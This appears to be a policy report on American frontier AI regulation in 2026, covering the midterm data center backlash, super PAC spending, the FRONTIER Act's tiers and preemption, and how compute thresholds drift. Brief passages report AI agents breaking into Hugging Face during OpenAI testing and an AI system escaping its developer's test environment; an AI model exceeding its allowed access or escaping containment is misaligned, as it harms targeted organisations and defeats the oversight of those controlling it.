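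Electricity bills are the usual explanation for the opposition, but how important they appear also depends on how the poll question is asked. In a poll published in August, Issues & Insights (2026) gave people a list of concerns about data centers. Two options, about keeping electricity cheap and sparing the national grid, together drew 58% of answers, while 13% chose water use. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on a survey that instead asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Only 10% mentioned utility costs, while 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the effect on their quality of life and 13% a distrust of AI or its industry.

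People in that 13% are the most likely to care about rules for developers. One respondent wanted AI to be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment," which is close to the argument for testing models before release. The others mostly objected to how data centers affect their neighbors.

Arnold's idea of a traceable cost helps explain why this issue spread. Households get an electricity bill every month and can see the data center they suspect of raising it, while a dangerous model that nobody tested gives them no such bill. The issue could spread without people blaming data centers alone. In a poll of contested areas, Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* found that 37% blamed the utility companies and 33% blamed industries that use a lot of energy, such as data centers, cryptocurrency and AI.

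On Election Day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC reported in the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Voters took the restrictive side on all but one, rejecting extra review of industrial projects in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures banned construction, while others set a temporary pause, limited energy use or only advised officials to act. Other trackers reported somewhat different totals.

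These votes are better evidence of opinion than the polls, because voters were making a decision with consequences. But they aren't a representative sample of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and a town is more likely to hold such a vote if residents are already angry.

Local data center bans also have little to do with compute thresholds. A ban applies to a building, including one used for streaming or online banking, whereas a threshold applies to a model wherever its developer trains it. A company that loses a site in Ohio can train the same model in another state, and its duties under California's SB 53 would stay the same.

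### Jobs, Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face

The evidence on jobs is thinner than the evidence on data centers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stood for voters' fear of losing their livelihoods to AI. But his group campaigns on AI safety, and none of the four kinds of objection that Talking Points Memo lists concerned jobs. Some people saw data centers as a source of work. Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* describes union members defending proposed projects at crowded town council meetings.

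Pay may matter more to voters than unemployment. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed 447 swing voters in May and June. A ban on using AI and personal data to set wages or prices was one of the three proposals most likely to move them toward a Democrat. The other two were higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance for everyone, so these voters may have seen AI as another way for companies to take their money.

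Two events in 2026 were much closer to the dangers that threshold laws address. In the spring, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That summer, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. From July 11 to 13, these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

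The break-in looks like the dramatic event in Downs's account of public attention, but neither it nor Mythos can explain why AI's salience began to rise, because Blue Rose had already found in January that AI was gaining faster than any other issue. Mythos also seems to have changed few minds. Between Annenberg's surveys before and after it appeared, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, but broader views of AI stayed about the same. In late May, Napolitan News Service (2026) found that voters in both parties still most often named the economy as the top issue, followed by Iran and foreign policy.

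Annenberg's second survey may have been too early to capture reactions to the break-in. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, concern about AI grew over the year amid the data center backlash and a series of hacks. The report doesn't separate their effects, and nobody appears to have published a survey that asked the same people about AI just before and just after July. The break-in may have influenced voters less than their power bills, which kept arriving afterward, because it harmed a company that most of them had probably never heard of.

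### The campaign money and the Bores primary

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation, and both drew most of their money from people in technology. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and sought light federal rules in place of state laws. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which had also campaigned against SB 1047. Public First, led by a Democratic and a Republican former member of Congress, favored transparency requirements for frontier developers and opposed preemption, so it was the closest thing to a campaign fund for threshold laws. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to HR NEWS (2026). Anthropic's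 chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The figures come from NDTV Profit and date from just after the election. The candidates Leading the Future backed won more often mainly because many of them were in safe seats and would have won without its help.

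Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. On June 23, he lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led 39.1% to 35%.

It is impossible to say whether the AI money decided the race, or which side it helped, so the result is not a clear warning to sponsors of AI laws. The margin was four points, and several groups spent heavily. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher had endorsements from Governor Hochul and the retiring incumbent, and a group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him.

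Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI." He had an obvious interest in saying so, but other observers quoted there also thought the attacks might have helped him by letting him run against the industry. Culpepper's theory suggests that such attacks are risky because businesses have their greatest advantage when few people are paying attention, and a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign attracts attention.

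The victory also cost Leading the Future further donations from two donors. Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million after objections from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

Both networks then largely withdrew. According to HR NEWS's summary of an Intercept analysis of federal records, they put $50.7 million into the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. The larger totals in the table probably include more than direct spending on candidates. As of October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although it had reported $34 million in cash. The leftover money can still influence Congress, since members know the group could spend it against them in 2028.

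The industry's most visible effort in the general election failed. A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat, in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

Winning candidates didn't always agree with their backers either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's race for governor and ultimately supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI.

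### What the campaigns talked about

Super PAC advertisements often had little to do with the policy that their donors cared about. One of Leading the Future's attacks on Bores concerned his former job at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the federal immigration agency. That job was likely to anger Democratic primary voters but was unrelated to the RAISE Act's duties. Journalists wrote much more about the two networks' spending than about the content of their advertisements, so some advertisements may have mentioned reporting or audits.

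The candidates' own themes are better documented. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after attacking his votes for tax breaks for data center developers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa criticized Governor Greg Abbott for pausing data center permits "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. Andrews ran on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia came closer to the concerns behind threshold laws in his victory speech, when he accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning of human extinction, but that remark did not address what developers should have to report.

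Two new members of the House had written state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in California with help from Public First. So did Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who had made his work on AI legislation central to his campaign. The Colorado law covers automated decisions such as hiring and doesn't depend on training compute, so of the two, only Wiener had sponsored threshold laws. He also had a long record on housing and other subjects, and many of his voters may never have heard of either of his AI bills.

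Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, another candidate that Public First supported, promised after the election to seek federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI. A frontier reporting requirement would fit that promise, but so would many weaker laws.

### Mandate on AI or anger about prices

Many Democrats and their allies read the result as a mandate. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said in a statement on election day that protecting people from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the new majority, as Miller and colleagues report. A few Republicans agreed that the issue had hurt them. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said that AI and data centers were certainly a factor and that talk of beating China had not persuaded voters where the party needed it to.

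The Talking Points Memo article offers the best statistical support for this view. In the August survey it reports, 48% of people who opposed local data centers planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Part of that gap exists because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers, but the association remained after controls for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. The survey doesn't show which came first. Some people may have chosen a Democrat because they disliked data centers, and others may have picked up the view from a candidate they already liked.

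The rival explanation is that concern about AI reflected a wider discontent. KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which about 80% of voters put the economy or the cost of living among their top issues, and only about a third approved of Trump's performance as president. Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that 42% of registered voters told Pew in July that they thought of their congressional vote as a vote against Trump. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm election, and in 2026 it also had to defend high prices and an unpopular war.

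Even people who campaigned on data centers described them in economic terms. Lori Lodes, president of the advocacy group Climate Power, told reporters that the issue "really defined affordability for folks." But anger about power bills does not necessarily help Democrats. In New Jersey's 2025 election for governor, voters who called electricity a major problem favored the Republican candidate, according to CBS News (2025), though he lost. A Democrat held the office at the time, which suggests that these voters blamed whoever was in charge.

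The state results fit the economic explanation slightly better. Brown and Hinojosa talked about data centers constantly in Ohio and Texas, so if local campaigns had made AI decisive, more voters there should have called it important. But 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, compared with 53% in Mississippi and 56% nationally. These differences are small enough to be chance. Heavy campaigning may still have changed how people there voted on the issue without leading more of them to call it important.

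Abbott's defeat also makes it harder to read the results as a mandate. He had turned against new data centers before the election and lost anyway. Voters may have doubted him, as Hinojosa hoped they would, or they may have been voting mainly against his party. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area and still voted Republican, so the issue did not outweigh party loyalty for them.

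Voters seem to have given local governments a clear instruction about data centers and Congress a much vaguer one about AI. The data center issue probably won Democrats some votes, especially where utility bills had risen, but how many is unknown. The election provides almost no direct evidence of voters' views on compute thresholds, since no candidate lost for opposing one and no ballot measure proposed one.

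The campaign may nevertheless have begun to make AI a partisan issue. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows that in July, 23% of adults said they agreed with the Republicans on AI policy, 22% with the Democrats and 51% with neither, the highest "neither" figure among 12 issues. By October, 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. Trump publicly defended data centers between July and October, and the Secret Congress theory predicts that his involvement would split opinion by party.

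So far the split is mostly over how important the issue is. In a Pew survey, 44% of voters backing Republican candidates said they disliked leaders who support building data centers nearby, and only 14% said they liked this in a leader. A Republican in Congress could therefore support some restrictions on the industry without offending most of the party's voters, though this might offend Trump.

Legislators will act on their own interpretation of the result, whether or not it is correct. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members would be more afraid of opposing voters than of the industry's spending. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that no AI regulation can pass the Senate without 60 votes.

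## 2026: how Congress has handled the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, two members of the House of Representatives published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. On July 23, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned its rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order and SB 53, and as introduced it would have replaced state laws like SB 53 with federal duties. Over the next four months, people argued about those state laws, about auditors and about which committees should handle AI, but hardly anyone argued about the threshold.

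### A draft for eight committees

The June draft had four parts, covering frontier developers, workers, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* mentions penalties for using AI to impersonate government officials and new questions about AI in federal surveys. The draft would also have renewed a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

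The draft's rules for frontier developers resembled California's. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year would have had to publish a safety framework, and licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether they followed it. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people used them.

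The sponsors wanted to keep the effort bipartisan. They wrote in an op-ed that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans joined them in releasing the draft, and the trade associations BSA and ITI supported it. But the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). One co-chair, Ted Lieu, had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte in the previous Congress.

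Most of the opposition was to preemption. The labor federation AFL-CIO told MeriTalk that it would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but could not accept limits on what states did for workers (*House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, had started running advertisements in Massachusetts that week to pressure Trahan. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

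On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban. One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had sponsored a threshold bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed," and the bill died in that chamber. Party loyalty can't explain the objection, since the bill came from a Republican in a Republican state.

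The draft's length caused a separate problem. The House sends a bill to every committee with authority over part of its contents, and Obernolte's draft could have gone to eight. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills. The article is unclear about whether all 11 or only some went to the House Science Committee, which in July approved the ones it received. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

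He hoped to put the pieces back together in time for a vote in December. The sponsors' reason for splitting and then recombining the package was to get it through the committees, whereas Arnold describes omnibus bills as a way to hide painful measures from voters. Even on its own, the FRONTIER Act went to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In early September, LegiScan listed no action on the bill after the day of introduction.

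### The three tiers

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) first applies a compute criterion, then sorts developers into tiers by financial criteria. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the government |
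| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Hire a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

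AI spending covers development, training, security and evaluation. The compute total includes fine-tuning and other later training, as it does under California law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. For the very large developers, the bill adds "independent verification organizations", which must judge whether the framework itself is adequate. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. These verifiers report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to say how it will correct any problems, and the verifier has another seven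 to say whether that is enough.

The lowest tier's duties are light. A company's report on a new model must include the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but only large developers are required to have a framework. A smaller company without one could therefore truthfully report that it had made no such assessments.

The bill's incident-reporting rules are stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and must report the theft of a model's parameters even if no one has been hurt. They must also report any loss of control over a model, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control". OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control.

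The bill's strongest power is in a later section on emergencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. A company that disobeyed an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the penalty for breaking the reporting rules.

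SB 1047 would also have stopped some releases, but it left developers to decide beforehand whether their models were too dangerous and risk a lawsuit if they were wrong. The FRONTIER Act requires a federal official to make a written finding and defend it at a hearing if the company asks for one. That should worry companies less, but it also means the Act can stop a release only if the official is willing to act.

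### One company's path through the tiers

Suppose the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, the day a new company opened, and that the company began training its first model above 10^26 operations in 2028:

| Year | AI spending that year | Revenue that year | Spending over 36 months | Revenue over 36 months | Tier on the following January 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.2 billion | None | $0.2 billion | None | Not covered |
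| 2028 | $0.6 billion | $20 million | $0.8 billion | $20 million | Frontier developer |
| 2029 | $1.2 billion | $100 million | $2 billion | $120 million | Large |
| 2030 | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | $5.8 billion | $1.62 billion | Large |
| 2031 | $6 billion | $4 billion | $11.2 billion | $5.6 billion | Very large |

The bill tests these totals on the first day of every month. If the company spends and earns evenly through each year, its spending reaches $1 billion by March 1, 2029, and its revenue passes $50 million by May 1. It becomes a large developer that day and has 90 days, until the end of July, to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

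Under SB 53, the same company would not have to publish a framework until January 2031, after its first year with more than $500 million in revenue. The federal test would cover it 20 months earlier. For companies that spend heavily before they sell much, the federal test is an improvement on a revenue test, and it is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025.

It doesn't deal with a company that sells nothing. If this company had spent the same $12 billion over five years and kept its models for its own research, it would still be in the lowest tier at the end of 2031, with no framework or audit required. It might not have to publish reports on its models either, since that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report incidents.

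The company becomes very large in December 2031, which would normally give it 90 days to hire a verifier. But the duty can't begin until a year after the government has licensed the first verifier with room for a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified for a license.

### Preemption, auditors and secrecy

The draft barred states from regulating how companies develop AI. The July version barred them only from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's summary named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause targeted.

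Narrowing the bill's preemption separated rules for frontier developers from the more popular state laws that had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act once preemption no longer reached child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would also replace the state rules it preempts with federal ones.

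The bill's federal rules might take effect only after it has preempted state laws. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, AVERI, an institute that works on AI audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked its sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal ones were ready. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. Verification would start later still, since the Commerce Department would first have to write licensing rules and then license a verifier. If preemption began at once, California could lose the power to enforce its disclosure rules a year before any federal framework was due.

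AVERI also wanted clearer rules on auditing. A developer chooses and pays its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this mainly by letting the Commerce Department revoke the license of a verifier whose clients' safeguards fail, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Victims of a disaster could generally sue a licensed verifier for approving the model only over deaths and serious injuries, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations might take the work without some protection of this kind, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But this protection leaves the public dependent almost entirely on the department's willingness to revoke licenses.

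The bill's supporters said less about confidentiality. The sponsors' statement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, on that week's news of an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment. She said it was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Yet under the bill, developers report incidents in confidence, only officials who need the information may see the reports, and Congress gets anonymous totals once a year. State attorneys general can ask for copies, so someone outside the federal government could raise an alarm, but journalists and researchers would have little information about incidents. They could read more about audits, because companies must publish redacted audit reports.

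The June draft already required incident reports before the break-in happened, so the break-in did not inspire the bill. It did give the sponsors an argument for what they had already written, which Downs's theory suggests is a good position for them to be in.

### Who argued about the numbers

Nobody prominent appears to have disputed the 10^26 threshold. It had been in federal and state texts for almost three years, and both supporters and opponents of the bill treated it as settled. The dollar thresholds changed between June and July from one annual revenue test to two pairs of revenue and spending tests, but this didn't become a public argument either, and the published statements don't show who had asked for the change. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for tying coverage to AI investment, which he said would limit it to a "handful of companies" and spare start-ups.

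The FRONTIER Act's definitions are numbered, but other sections refer to them by letter, so the clause that defines a frontier developer points to a "subsection (l)" that doesn't exist. The error suggests that few people had checked this part closely by the time the bill was introduced. The letters match the order of the numbers, presumably because an earlier version used letters, so a court would have little trouble working out what Congress meant.

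Another drafting error could matter more. The bill is meant for the richest developers, and both of its financial tests count a developer together with its affiliates so that a rich company can't avoid them by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the bill defines affiliates only as companies connected "through an intermediary." Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns its laboratory directly, so the parent's money wouldn't count. Congress would almost certainly fix the mistake before passing the bill.

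### What legislators know, and what else they have to do

Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, and he has influence in his party as leader of the House Republicans' policy committee. Trahan has written several bills on the transparency of social media companies. Most members of Congress have neither technical training nor experience writing technology bills, so they have to decide whose judgment to trust, as legislators did with SB 1047.

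The best survey of American officials on this subject is older and covers local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Only 30% said they felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% felt inadequately informed. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years.

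Although they felt uninformed, most local officials thought the government should regulate AI. The share rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The survey asked about subjects such as privacy, retraining and the safety of AI systems in use, so it can't show what local officials would have thought of a compute threshold. It is also weak evidence about Congress in 2026, since members of Congress have committee staff and have had three more years to learn. Still, it fits the pattern in public polls, where people support regulation more confidently than they answer questions about how to do it.

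State legislators' workload on AI has grown along with interest in it. Hatz and colleagues cite a count of 191 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The two counts may define AI bills differently, but that can't explain all of a sixfold difference.

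CCIA uses such figures to argue for preemption. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly because companies would adopt AI faster and pay more tax. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the value of replacing three laws that apply to a few frontier developers.

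Congress was short of time. Trahan told Bloomberg Government, in *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026), that she would not have started if she didn't think something had to happen that year. On September 16, 107 House Democrats sent Speaker Mike Johnson a letter asking him to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Signing a letter takes a few minutes, and the signers could expect Johnson to refuse, so the letter is better evidence that they wanted voters to see them acting on AI than that they had studied the bills.

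### After the election

Obernolte had hoped that the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Broadband Breakfast's reports on the bill late that month mention neither a hearing nor a vote. Congress gave more attention to AI chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia and its sales to China led to plans for testimony in both chambers, and how House leaders of both parties backed adding export restrictions to the annual defense bill. The chip rules are at least as technical as the FRONTIER Act, but they involved a scandal and a foreign rival, and could be added to a bill that Congress nearly always passes.

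The midterms changed what Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, could ask for. On November 19, she published an outline of a revised version in which federal law would set a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. The revision would let a state require developers to report incidents within 48 hours, which the July bill would have prohibited. If a state law required faster incident reports but weaker audits, the comparison would be harder, and a court or an official would have to decide whether the law was "more protective."

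The outline also extended independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

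The Secret Congress theory would predict this outcome, since a bill that two members wrote across party lines began to lose its Republican sponsor after AI became a campaign issue. But the new majority is a simpler explanation. In July, Democrats needed Republican votes to pass anything through the House, and had to accept preemption to get them. From January they would not need those votes, so Trahan had less reason to keep accepting preemption. Democrats might have to accept it again later, because a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain for this reason. The July bill expires with the old Congress on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

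Democrats also had to decide who would handle AI legislation. A select committee on AI could avoid the problem that had forced Obernolte and Trahan to cut their draft into 11 pieces. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become speaker in January, had declined in October to rule one out. By November, several incoming committee chairs were working against the idea because a select committee would take subjects away from theirs, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. The chairs had more to lose than before, because voters now cared about AI and whoever held the hearings would get the coverage. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had not given his view on a joint committee.

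Members who didn't want to wait for that decision formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Its chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. More than two dozen House members had joined by the end of the month. A caucus is a voluntary group and can't approve bills or issue subpoenas. This one plans to help write legislation. After an AI system fails or someone compromises it, the caucus also plans to ask members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what happened. The incident reports required by the FRONTIER Act were supposed to provide some of that information.

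## How the thresholds have held up since 2023

The American threshold of 10^26 operations and the European one of 10^25 have not changed since 2023. But developers now train many more models above 10^25, and they can train more capable models with 10^24 operations than they could then. A threshold can therefore become ineffective while its text stays the same, which is much harder to notice than a repeal.

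### Five ways a threshold can fail

| How it fails | What happens | What voters can see | What legislators can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The government cancels the rule | An announcement, often one of many that day | The announcement, or a bill to vote on |
| Preemption | Federal law stops states from enforcing their own rules | A vote in Congress, usually on a larger bill | The clause itself, and complaints from state officials |
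| Drift | Spending and training methods change while the text does not | Nothing | Expert estimates, if someone sends them |
| Avoidance | A developer gets a capable model without crossing the threshold | Nothing | Nothing, unless an employee speaks up |
| Weak enforcement | A company miscounts or fails to report, and no one checks | A missing report, if the law requires publication | The enforcement office's budget and cases |

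Repeal and preemption happen on a known date, so opponents can organize against them. This helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, because state officials who stood to lose power read the clause and complained. Biden's reporting rule still ended along with the rest of his order.

Preemption could also go wrong later, in a way that few members of Congress would foresee when they voted. The FRONTIER Act would ban state disclosure rules and replace them with federal ones, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, points out that the bill does not make the ban depend on the federal rules. If a court struck down the federal rules, for example as forced speech, the ban could remain in force without them. This isn't certain, because American courts ask whether Congress would have wanted the rest of a law without the part they remove. Congress could settle the matter by adding one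 sentence to the bill.

Drift needs no opponent at all, and it has been moving the thresholds in two directions at once.

### More models above the thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep buying more computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates how many more. It projects that the total compute companies use for AI will grow about fourfold a year, and assumes that 30% to 40% of it will go into training models for release. It then divides that training compute among large and small models following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

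| Threshold | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The most recent count is vaguer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note on the Illinois law of July 2026, puts "only a handful" of models above 10^26 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

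These figures are roughly in line with the forecast. Growth at a constant percentage rate from two models in April 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028 would have produced about seven by July 2026. Steady growth between the law firm's two projections would give about 56 models in 2028, below the forecast's median but within its range. Both counts are uncertain because leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

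The forecast may overstate how many models European officials will have to deal with, because it includes models that developers release only outside Europe, such as in China. It may also understate the number, because its database covers only notable models and it leaves out companies that modify other developers' models.

The number of regulated models can grow without adding many regulated companies. One developer might own ten of the 81 models. Under California's SB 53, it would write a single safety framework for all ten and a report on each. The $500 million revenue test also exempts most newcomers from the heavier duties. The European threshold has no revenue test, so small companies are more likely to complain there that it covers too much. Regional banks near the $50 billion threshold did much of the lobbying to raise it, and AI developers approaching 10^25 could do the same.

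### More capability below them

Training has also become more efficient, so developers need fewer operations to get the same result. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year, and warns that SB 53's threshold will miss powerful models while still covering old, inefficient ones. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute language models needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14), a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year.

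With a threefold gain each year, a result that once took 10^26 operations takes this many after three years:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

With a sixfold gain, slightly faster than the top of Ho's range, the figure is much lower:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

At either rate, a developer in October 2026 could train a model as capable as one that would have taken 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order, while staying below both the American and European thresholds.

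DeepSeek's V3 suggests that a threefold yearly reduction in training compute is realistic. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. V3 came out 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10^24, and outscored the original GPT-4 on common tests. That is a sixfold reduction in 21 months, or 2.8-fold a year. But V3 became famous for being cheap to train, so this comparison probably overstates the usual rate.

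The European threshold drifts in the same way. After three years of sixfold annual gains, a result that took 10^25 operations would take 4.6 × 10^22, less than half of even the lower European threshold of 10^23.

Two techniques can reduce training compute further. Distillation can cut it up to about tenfold, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The other technique is to use more compute for each answer, for example by having the model write many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer allows a hundredfold reduction in training compute. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual amount can reduce it between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold.

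The table applies these savings to a result that took 10^26 operations three years earlier:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Efficiency alone | With a tenfold saving from distillation | With a hundredfold saving from more compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
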